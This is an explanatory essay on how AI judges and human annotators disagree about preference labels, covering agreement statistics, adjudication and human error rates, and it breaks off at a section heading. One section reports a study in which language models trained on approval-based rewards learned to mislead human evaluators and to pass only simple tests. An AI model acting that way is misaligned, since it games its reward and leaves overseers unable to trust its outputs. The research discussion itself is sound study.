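# Who is right when AI judges and human annotators disagree about which response is better

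## What would it mean for a preference label to be right?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt someone judged better, or that the two tied. The responses usually come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers collect preference labels in large numbers to train new models and to rank finished ones. At first the labels came from people, but many now come from an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to do the same job for less money.

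A person and an AI judge sometimes prefer different responses in the same pair, which makes it a disputed pair. To say who was right, we need some idea of what makes a label right. That is easy enough when the question asks for a sum or a date, but it isn't obvious that a preference between two birthday toasts can be right or wrong.

### Where the labels come from

Annotators are often paid by the task. Researchers call them crowdworkers if nobody has screened them for expertise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did something similar for InstructGPT, an early chatbot model. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI. It screened them for judgement rather than subject knowledge. Candidates had to agree with the researchers about which texts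 were sensitive and how to rank sample responses. A contractor then saw one prompt with four to nine responses, graded each, and ranked them. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the writer wanted.

Users who judge answers to their own prompts don't have to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. On Chatbot Arena, a public website since renamed Arena, visitors type their own prompts and get answers from two unnamed models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it doesn't pay voters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) assumes that chatbot users know their own fields better than hired annotators do, but vary a good deal in how attentive they are.

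*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 response pairs, built for the chip company NVIDIA and labelled by experts, who cost more than ordinary annotators. Science labellers needed a relevant degree, code labellers needed work experience as software engineers, and labellers for languages other than English needed to be fluent in them. Three to five people independently judged each pair. They rated one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or marked neither as valid, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use language models, because the labels were meant to reflect human judgement. The team then averaged the three labels that were closest together, or discarded the pair if even those were too far apart.

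"Expert" can mean different things, though. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) counted its 58 labellers as expert-level because most were graduate students, and paid them $20 for judging 20 questions. The questions came at random from eight categories, including creative writing and coding, so labellers may have judged questions outside their field. They could skip up to five questions and see a reference solution for some of the mathematics and reasoning questions.

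An AI judge works from a written prompt. The one Zheng and colleagues used tells the model to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must compare the two responses in words, ignore their order and length, and finish with a code for A, B or a tie. Since a model may still favour a response because of its position, researchers often run the comparison twice with the order swapped. The pipeline in *TaP* (2025) does this with several models as judges. Human and AI labels are not always clearly separate, because some projects mix the sources. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human annotators produce "gold" labels, and language models then produce a larger set of "silver" labels, guided by the human preferences.

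### What developers do with them

In training, the labels often go first into a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

If responses A and B have equal scores, the probability that a label favours A is 50%. If A leads by 2 points, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. When A leads by 2, the penalty is 0.13 for a label in favour of A and 2.13 for a label in favour of B, so a label that contradicts the scores changes them more. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

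The formula has no term for truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, in which case the reward model will learn to reward it too. Systematic labelling errors like this do far more harm than random ones. Suppose labellers pick the better response 70% of the time on some type of pair, and the other 30% are random slips. The best-fitting gap is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points in favour of the better response, which is smaller than it should be but has the right sign. Now suppose 70% of them pick the worse response because it is longer. The gap becomes −0.85, and more labels from the same people will only make the estimate of that wrong number more precise.

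Ranking chatbots uses the same formula, with one score per chatbot instead of one per response. Arena computes its public leaderboard this way from visitors' votes, and compares the method to the Elo ratings of chess players.

### Three kinds of dispute

People and AI judges can fall out over a pair for quite different reasons. Here are three invented cases.

A preference label can be wrong because the annotator missed a factual or logical error. For example, a user asks how many days lie between 20 February and 5 March 2024. One response gives 14. The other gives 13, with a neat week-by-week breakdown that overlooks the leap day. The human annotator picks the second response and the AI judge picks the first. The annotator is wrong, which anyone can check on a calendar.

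A preference label can be wrong because the judge missed an instruction or the user's intention. Suppose a user asks for an email requesting that the landlord repair the boiler, and says not to mention last month's late rent. One response is polished but opens with an apology for the late rent, while the other is plainer and leaves the rent out. The AI judge picks the polished one, which goes against the user's instruction even though nothing in it is false.

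A disagreement can be a matter of taste. A user wants a toast for a colleague's fiftieth birthday, and one response is warm while the other is dry and teasing. Both would do. The annotator prefers the warm one, the AI judge picks the teasing one, and it is hard to see what either could have got wrong.

Real pairs are messier, because one response may be more accurate while the other follows the instructions better or reads better, and someone has to decide which matters more. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI judges, proposes considering first whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and only then its style. For the question "What is the capital of Spain?", the response "1+1=2" is true but should lose to "Barcelona", which at least tries to answer. "Barcelona" should lose to "Madrid", which is correct. Style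 would matter only if both responses said Madrid.

This is a proposal, and others may reject it. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data. In the final evaluations, contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first, unless one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were low. A contractor could therefore have given the same pair opposite labels at the two stages and followed instructions both times. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to start from overall helpfulness and to weigh how much each error matters instead of counting errors. In their example, a response that names the right winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that gets the date and city right but names the wrong winner. Marking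 each response as correct or incorrect would not decide between them, since both contain mistakes.

Strictly ranking correctness above style also gives odd results when an error is small. It favours a thin travel itinerary with no errors over a rich, well-planned one with one wrong museum closing time, and many travellers would disagree. The ranking has no separate place for harm, either. It is most appealing when the whole point of the question is to get the right answer, such as the value of an integral.

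A preference label can only be right relative to some rule, and an AI judge and a human annotator who disagree may be using different rules. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues gave their AI judge lists six considerations and doesn't rank them.

### Who can settle a dispute

Adjudication means using a third source to decide which response in a disputed pair is better. The judge's share of disputes is the fraction of disputed pairs on which that source agrees with the AI judge. Researchers can use three kinds of source.

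An answer key is a reference answer, a proof check or a set of software tests that marks a response correct or incorrect. Tan and colleagues used existing keys to build their test. They had one strong model answer each question several times, checked every answer, and kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Each pair then held one correct and one incorrect response, so the label didn't depend on anyone's opinion. An answer key is ideal for settling the leap-day dispute, but it can't help when both responses are correct or both are incorrect, and no key exists for toasts or most advice. Some of the project's automatic checkers also marked correct answers wrong because of small formatting differences, so the researchers had a language model check the answers again and discarded cases where the two checks disagreed.

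Further annotation means having the pair labeled again, usually by one or more new annotators, which catches slips. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time. But if most people make the same mistake on a pair, so that each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time. Adding annotators makes the verdict steadier, but on pairs like that it also makes the verdict less accurate. It also matters whether the new annotators know what the AI judge and the original annotator chose.

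An expert can settle questions of fact that have no answer key, such as whether a legal explanation is sound or a piece of code will break under load. But experts are slow and expensive, and they can't know what the user meant. The person with the cold flat is the best authority on the boiler email, but is usually not available to ask. On matters of taste, an expert is one more person with a preference, so nobody can settle the dispute over the toast. A survey could establish that 60 readers in 100 prefer the warm version, but that is a fact about readers, and the other 40 would not be mistaken.

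### Counting agreement

The simplest way to compare two labellers is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which they give the same label. Some of that agreement would occur even if neither had read the responses. Suppose a company compares its new chatbot with its old one on 100 prompts, and a human annotator and an AI judge label every pair (the numbers are invented):

| | Human chose new | Human chose old | Total |
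|---|---|---|---|
| **AI judge chose new** | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| **AI judge chose old** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 62 + 12 = 74 pairs, so the agreement rate is 74%, and 26 pairs are in dispute. Now imagine that each labels at random but keeps to the same totals. Both would choose the new chatbot on 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of pairs and the old one on 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. Chance agreement is therefore 62%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the two labellers actually fill:

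kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, suggests interpreting kappa by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Here the two labellers disagree on 26% of pairs, about two thirds of the 38% expected by chance.

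The figure depends on how chance agreement is defined. Vanbelle and colleagues describe two common alternatives to Cohen's definition. If each labeller tosses a fair coin, chance agreement is 50% and kappa for the same table rises to 0.48. If both use a coin weighted by the average of their totals, kappa is 0.31. A kappa reported without its definition is therefore hard to interpret. For graded labels ("slightly better", "much better"), researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

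When several people label the same pair of responses, Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen labellers give the same label. By this measure, an AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairings of people agrees, so human agreement is one third. An AI judge that picks A matches two of the three people and scores two thirds.

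Ties complicate the comparison because projects differ in how much they encourage ties and how they count them. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, Zheng and colleagues asked people to use the tie button sparingly, and Wang and colleagues told annotators who saw a tie to slightly prefer the shorter response. An AI judge may also reverse its verdict when the order of the responses changes. Zheng and colleagues record such a reversal as a tie, while Tan and colleagues, whose pairs always contain one correct response, count it as a wrong answer. Allowing ties also lowers the rate at which two labellers choosing at random would agree, from a half to a third.

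Counting ties can change the agreement rate a lot. Suppose two labellers judge 100 pairs of responses. On 50 pairs, both name a winner, and they name the same one 40 times. On the other 50, at least one of them calls a tie, and both do so 15 times. The agreement rate is 80% (10 pairs in dispute) without the pairs where either labeller called a tie, and 55% (45 in dispute) with them.

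## How often do AI judges and people disagree, and what can agreement rates not tell us?

Ties change the real agreement rates almost as much as the invented ones. The best-known measurements date from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with human labellers. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a small model with no chat training. The 58 labellers cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged all the pairs. For a second comparison, the team drew 3,000 votes at random from Chatbot Arena.

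| Who is compared | Agreement counting ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench, first turn:** GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| **MT-Bench, first turn:** two people | 63% | 81% |
| **MT-Bench, second turn:** GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| **MT-Bench, second turn:** two people | 67% | 82% |
| **Chatbot Arena:** GPT-4 and a voter | 64% | 87% |
| **Chatbot Arena:** GPT-3.5 and a voter | 54% | 83% |
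| **Chatbot Arena:** Claude and a voter | 53% | 84% |

On MT-Bench first turns, GPT-4 and a person gave different labels 34% of the time including ties and 15% of the time excluding them. Arena votes can't show how often two people disagree, because each voter judged answers to their own prompt.

The 85% figure leaves out ties, so it covers only 859 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. Because a reversed verdict counts as a tie, the excluded comparisons include the pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted itself. Those pairs were probably among the hardest to judge.

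The agreement rate also depends on which chatbots are being compared. When two chatbots won about equally often, GPT-4 and the labellers agreed on roughly 70% of untied votes. As the gap between the chatbots widened, agreement rose to nearly 100%. MT-Bench contains many lopsided pairs, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, where the better answer is usually easy to pick. A developer checking whether this week's version of a chatbot beats last week's should expect agreement closer to 70%.

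The AI judges agreed with one another more than with the voters. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and Claude gave the same label on 95% of Arena pairs, and GPT-3.5 and Claude did so on 96%. These rates are consistent with the judges all being right where the voters were careless, but also with the judges sharing the same biases.

### Why 85% against 81% doesn't settle who is more accurate

Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 matched human preferences about as well as people matched each other's. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time, but these figures don't show that GPT-4 was right more often than a typical labeller.

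The four-point difference is not very solid. The 81% is based on 479 comparisons. The standard error of the difference would be about two points if all the votes were independent, but they were not, because each labeller cast many of them. On second turns, counting ties, people agreed with each other slightly more than with GPT-4.

A larger study would fix that, but the inference would still be unsound. Suppose people and an AI judge label 100 pairs of responses, and in each pair 90% of people prefer the same response, which I'll call the popular one. Two people then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If the judge picks the popular response in 94 pairs and the unpopular one in 6, it agrees with a person 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1 ≈ 85% of the time. These rates are close to the MT-Bench figures, but we can't tell from them which responses are better.

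If the popular response is the better one in all 100 pairs, the judge is right on 94 and a typical person on 90. But suppose the popular response is worse in 30 pairs, say because it is longer and more confident but contains an error. If the judge picks the popular response in all 30, its 6 unpopular choices fall among the other 70, so it is right on 64 pairs, while a typical person is right on 66. The typical person is now more accurate than the judge, although the agreement rates are the same.

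The same ambiguity appears in a much larger comparison, *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), in which 54 models and three trained annotators graded 1,994 answers against reference answers. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.80. Four models' agreement with the annotators exceeded that average by more than the usual spread among the annotators, although the highest reached only 0.81. Han and colleagues called these models "super-consistent" and left open whether they were more reliable than people or were oversimplifying hard cases. A judge that always gives each answer the grade most common among the annotators will look super-consistent whether or not that grade is correct.

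Han and colleagues also warn against using correlation in place of agreement. A judge that marks every answer a little too harshly still ranks the answers as people do, so its scores can correlate almost perfectly with theirs even though it repeatedly gives the wrong grade. In their example, a judge whose scores are consistently 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

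Agreement rates also don't show whether a judge is more lenient or stricter than people. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with clinicians on 50 items about whether a medical AI had expressed enough uncertainty. GPT-5.5 was more lenient than the clinicians on 16 items and stricter on 1. The corresponding counts were 16 and 3 for Claude Opus, 12 and 3 for Gemini, and 10 and 4 for Grok. A judge that was more lenient on 9 items and stricter on 8 would have the same agreement rate as GPT-5.5, but its disagreements would largely cancel out in an average score. If the clinicians were right, GPT-5.5's disagreements would make an unsafe system look safer. Adding judges didn't help in this sample because all four were lenient more often than strict.

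Researchers still use agreement with humans to justify AI judges. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges with five experts on three kinds of score. The judge–human kappas were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, each within the range found between pairs of experts, and the paper cites this as support for using the judges on the whole benchmark. This is a sensible way to check that the judges score roughly as the experts would, but it doesn't show how well the experts score.

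Sometimes human annotators barely agree with each other. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators and three AI judges graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement on comprehensiveness was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works for more than two labellers and for graded scores. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges follow a pattern of their own and should not simply replace people. That may be right, but the average of three people who agree this little is noisy, so even an excellent judge might correlate weakly with it.

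### What disputed pairs reveal

If agreement can't show who is more accurate, adjudication can, and the arithmetic is short. Assume that each pair has one better response, that nobody may call a tie, and that a person and an AI judge each choose one response. Every pair then falls into one of four groups:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge right** | a | b |
| **Judge wrong** | c | d |

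The letters are shares of all pairs and add up to 1. The judge's accuracy is a + b and the human's is a + c, so the judge's accuracy minus the human's is b − c.

With only two responses to choose from, the labellers disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. The disagreement rate D is therefore b + c. The judge's share of disputes, s, is the part of D on which the judge is right, so b = sD and c = (1 − s)D. Substituting these into b − c gives:

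judge accuracy − human accuracy = D(2s − 1)

Suppose an AI judge and a human annotator disagree on 20% of pairs, and adjudicators side with the judge on 75% of those. The judge alone is right on 15% of all pairs and the human alone on 5%, so the judge is more accurate by 10 percentage points.

The derivation does not assume that the judge and the person err independently. The identity holds even if they learned from the same textbooks, or if the judge is a model trained on that person's labels, because it is only a count of cases.

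It also explains the invented example with the popular responses. D was about 15% in both cases. When the popular response was always better, the judge was right in about 64% of disputes, which put it 4 points ahead. When the popular response was worse in 30 pairs, the judge was right in only 43% of disputes and fell 2 points behind.

Since s lies between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed D. If every untied pair on MT-Bench's first turns had a right answer, a disagreement rate of 15% would mean that GPT-4's accuracy was within 15 percentage points of the labellers'. To narrow that range, someone has to find s, for example by having experts relabel disputed votes, as researchers later did with votes from Arena. Zheng and colleagues also showed labellers GPT-4's reasons, but doing so may change people's minds without establishing who was right.

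Estimating s takes less work than checking every pair. In the example with D = 20% and s = 75%, suppose a team already knows D and can adjudicate 100 pairs. If all 100 are disputed, the standard error of the accuracy gap is about 1.7 points. If the team draws the 100 from the whole set, only about 20 will be disputed, the other 80 will add nothing to the estimate of the gap, and the standard error will be about 3.9 points.

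They do matter for something else, though. Disputed pairs reveal the gap between the two accuracies but neither accuracy itself. A pair on which both labellers are wrong looks exactly like a pair on which both are right, since they agree either way. With D = 20% and s = 75%, all of these are possible:

| Both right | Both wrong | Judge accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 95% | 85% |
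| 60% | 20% | 75% | 65% |
| 40% | 40% | 55% | 45% |

The first judge is excellent and the third is little better than chance, but both are right in three quarters of their disagreements with people. A team that needs to know how good its labels are, not just which source is better, has to check some of the pairs on which the judge and people agree.

The identity needs adjusting if labellers may call ties. If A is the better response, the judge says B and the human says "tie", they disagree but both are wrong. The accuracy gap is still b − c, but D now includes disagreements in which both are wrong, so the 34% disagreement rate from MT-Bench should not be used in the formula. If neither response in a pair is better, the formula has no accuracies to compare.

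### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

Most teams that use AI judges have no answer key and can't pay experts to adjudicate hundreds of pairs, but they can often get a few human labels per item. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed tests that use these labels to assess whether a model could replace an annotator.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one annotator aside and treats the others' labels as the standard. On each item, the model and the excluded annotator each get a score equal to the share of the other annotators who gave the same label.

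Suppose three annotators choose A, A and B, and the model chooses A. If we set aside the third annotator, the model matches both of the others and that annotator matches neither, so the model wins. If we set aside the first annotator instead, the model and that annotator each match one of the remaining two, which is a draw and counts in favour of both.

Over all the items, this gives how often the model did at least as well as the annotator and how often the annotator did at least as well as the model. The model "beats" the annotator if its rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus a margin. The procedure repeats for each annotator, with a correction for running several tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

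The test includes a margin because models cost less than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 when the alternative is a crowdworker, 0.15 for a skilled annotator and 0.2 for an expert. With a margin of 0.2, a model whose rate is 75% can pass against an expert whose rate is 90%, given enough items. A model can therefore pass because it is good enough for its price, even if it is worse than the expert.

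They tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, where in the main results none of the six models beat any of the three experts, even with the generous margin. This included GPT-4o, a later model than the GPT-4 that Zheng and colleagues tested, although GPT-4o did at least as well as the absent expert 77% of the time on average.

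This reversal shows that these labels couldn't justify replacing the experts, but it is weak evidence that the models were worse than them. Each expert had labelled only about 82 items, and the average item had labels from about two experts, so the standard was often just one other person's label. The experts agreed with each other on 66% of labels, counting ties. Calderon and colleagues point out that models rarely pass when annotators disagree this much, because the comparison becomes too noisy.

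The test also has a more basic limit. The same paper proves that the best possible judge, by this measure, always gives the majority label, even when that label is wrong. In the earlier question about the number of days between 20 February and 5 March 2024, all three annotators might overlook the leap day. A judge that picked the correct answer would then match none of them and lose to each, while a judge that made the same mistake would draw with all three.

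The test also requires the same annotators to label many of the same items, and preference datasets often don't work that way. A large crowd may contribute a few labels each, and the published data may not record who gave which. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, get around this by swapping individual labels. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and draw three human labels for each item.
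2. Make a copy of this panel in which the model's label replaces one of the three human labels on every item.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed panel.
4. Repeat many times to see how much the difference varies from sample to sample.

The model passes only if a test shows, at the 5% significance level, that swapping in its labels lowers agreement by less than a set margin. An uncertain result counts as a failure, even if the mixed panel's agreement looks as high as the human panel's. By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha. On MultiPref, a set of human preference labels, the human panel's alpha was 0.28, so the margin was about 0.07. Swapping in labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33. Labels from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, lowered it to 0.12, well outside the margin.

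Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, though not every model could handle every kind. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompting method, and in 95 with the best method for each model. Most of the variation came from the task. Every model passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, and none passed on one about persuasion.

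In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the model's labels than without them. Omar and colleagues suggest that the model may then be a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. That is plausible when the labels people agree on are mostly correct, as in one case they were able to check, a set of small photographs with known contents. The average annotator was right about these 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

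But people seldom mislabel those photographs, and preference labels are a harder case. Omar and colleagues say that their test cannot detect errors that the model and the annotators share. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had a human alpha below 0.2, and one, on synthetic speech, had an alpha of 0.01. When people agree this little, a bad label can hardly lower agreement further, and the margin is at its widest. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. The researchers therefore recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

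A model may also pass overall but fail for particular groups of annotators. Omar and colleagues tested models on conversations that people had rated for safety, and four passed when all the annotators were pooled. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### How pooled labels flatter the judge

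A common shortcut is to combine several human labels into one, by majority or median, and then measure how often the judge agrees with it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a judge look better than people when it isn't.

An AI judge can seem better than people when it isn't, because a label pooled from several people is less noisy than any one person's. Suppose that each person is right on 70% of pairs, that the AI judge is exactly as accurate, and that all errors are independent. Two people agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A majority of three people is right about 78% of the time, so the judge agrees with the majority on 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.22 ≈ 61% of pairs, three points more than the rate at which two people agree.

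The remedy is to put a person through the same comparison. He and colleagues held out each human rater in turn and measured that person's agreement with the median of the others. They did this for ratings of code summaries, of the "commit messages" in which programmers describe a change, and of the readability of code itself. Three to nine people rated each item. They graded on a scale rather than choosing between two responses, but pooling preference labels creates the same problem.

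Scoring a held-out person against the pooled label of the other raters matters most where people disagree. On half of the 400 commit messages, the raters differed by at least two points about how well the message explained the reason for the change. On these messages, GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label was 0.63 and a held-out person's alpha with the pooled label of the other raters was 0.57, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4's lead looks much larger if its 0.63 is compared with the raters' alpha with each other, which was 0.40.

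Even this comparison isn't quite fair to people, because of how the disputed items are chosen. Raters may disagree on an item because it is hard to grade, or only because one of them made a mistake. Choosing the items on which raters disagreed therefore picks up the raters' mistakes, but not the judge's in the same way, since the judge's ratings play no part in the choice.

He and colleagues showed the size of this effect using code summaries. On the most disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out raters by 0.43 on whether the summary covered the right content. The researchers then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other raters' disagreements to determine which summaries counted as disputed. The human "judge" also seemed to beat humans, by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo led the same raters on the same summaries by only 0.26 on Java and 0.30 on Python.

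The pooling problem affects comparisons that measure the judge against a majority vote but measure each person against another individual. It doesn't explain the original 85% and 81%, because Zheng and colleagues compared both the judge and each person with individual people.

Over all items, the best judge from each of the original software studies agreed with the pooled labels less than a held-out person did, though the difference on readability was not statistically significant. Newer models did not consistently close the gap. For the content of Java summaries, the held-out raters' alpha was 0.84, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4-turbo, 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.52 for GPT-5.5 and 0.49 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models graded differently from the raters, but He and colleagues had only the raters' opinions to compare them with, so a model that noticed a flaw all three raters had missed would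 have had lower agreement with them.

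## How often, and why, do human annotators choose the wrong answer?

To count human errors, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check a language model's work on two kinds of problem. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a chatbot on reward-model scores.)

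For the reading task, 35 evaluators hired through Upwork saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run the program. Groups of three to five people with no time limit set the answer key for the reading questions. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34 per problem.

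To keep careless people out, the researchers gave each of the 45 readers and 20 programmers they hired ten practice items, and dropped those who did badly, cheated or simply agreed with the model. They paid readers $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Programmers got $9 for a confident verdict if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

The evaluators judged outputs from before and after the model was trained on rewards that imitate human approval. One reading setup used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the model earned a reward when its programs passed two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

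| Task and source of the reward | Error rate, before | Error rate, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading:** verdicts on arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Reading:** Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programs:** simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before the training, the readers did only a little better than a coin toss, which would give an error rate of 50%, and in one setup they did worse afterwards. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so neither group was slacking.

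The "after" figures need more caution than the "before" figures. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code for the reading task. It cut the stories off so early that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models were never given the stories. Under those conditions, training could only teach the model to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repaired the Arena-votes setup and used a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and the evaluators in the original study did misjudge the outputs they saw. But the rise in their error rate may greatly overstate the effect of ordinary training.

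Wen and colleagues also had people judge single outputs, whereas a preference label compares two. A simple model connects the two tasks. Suppose an annotator judges each response in a pair separately, accepts a wrong one with probability f, rejects a correct one with probability r, and tosses a coin if both get the same verdict. If the errors are independent, then for a pair with one correct response:

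chance of choosing the wrong response = fr + ½[f(1 − r) + (1 − f)r] = (f + r)/2

This is also the annotator's error rate on single responses when half of them are correct. With f = 40% and r = 20%, the rate is 30%. Real annotators may do better on pairs, because a contradiction between the responses shows them what to check. They may also do worse, if the wrong response looks better next to a correct but plain one.

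Error rates were lower in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which 475 people fact-checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and could search the web. Individually they matched the answer key 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote matched it 80.6% of the time. Each sentence received about five or six ratings. If five raters with that accuracy had made independent errors, their majority vote would have matched the key about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that many raters got the same sentences wrong. Some of the mistakes could also be in the key, which came from other, more careful human raters.

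Sorting tasks give similar figures. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) found that crowdworkers who assigned user comments to categories were right 55% to 63% of the time, and 72% in a smaller task split into stages. All these rates depend on the questions and the conditions, so none of them is a general human error rate. Knowing the causes of errors is more useful for predicting when they will occur.

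### Too little time

The reading passages were about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. At 250 words a minute, reading one takes about 15 minutes, five times the three-minute limit. The evaluators had to skim, search for a key phrase or rely on the model's argument.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people who had enough time were better than those who didn't at judging whether a source was relevant, whether it was trustworthy, and what position it took.

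In the fact-checking experiment, raters' individual accuracy without AI help also rose, from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later wave. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to practice, but some of it may have come from taking more time. The raters checked about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave and averaged 13 across the later wave's experiments.

How long annotators take is less informative, because a slow annotator may be careful or just stuck. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people corrected AI suggestions about tables, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower people did better when annotation time was compared by quartile.

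There is less evidence on whether pay reduces errors. Wen and colleagues paid annotators twice as much for a correct reading judgement as for an incorrect one, and error rates still exceeded 40%. They had no comparison group without the bonus, so error rates may have been much higher without it.

### Missing knowledge

The readers had everything they needed in the passage, but many preference labels require knowledge that isn't on the screen. An annotator comparing two explanations of a tax rule may not know which sentence to doubt, and extra minutes don't help much if they check the wrong one. In *Bias in the Loop*, accuracy was only 31% when spotting the mistake required a conceptual understanding of the annotation rules. Even professional contractors with relevant experience miss bugs that researchers have inserted into code.

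Search tools can supply some of the missing facts. Jain and colleagues tested an AI assistant on 280 sentences about which the assistant itself was unsure. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its work:

- Without help, raters were right 69.3% of the time.
- With its search results and quotations from web pages, they were right 73.3% of the time. They did better where the assistant's hidden verdict was correct (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) and no worse where it was wrong.
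- With its reasoning and verdict added, they reached 86% where the assistant was correct, but did worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Overall there was no significant gain.

Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the assistant's confidence, made them less accurate.

### Trust in a confident tone

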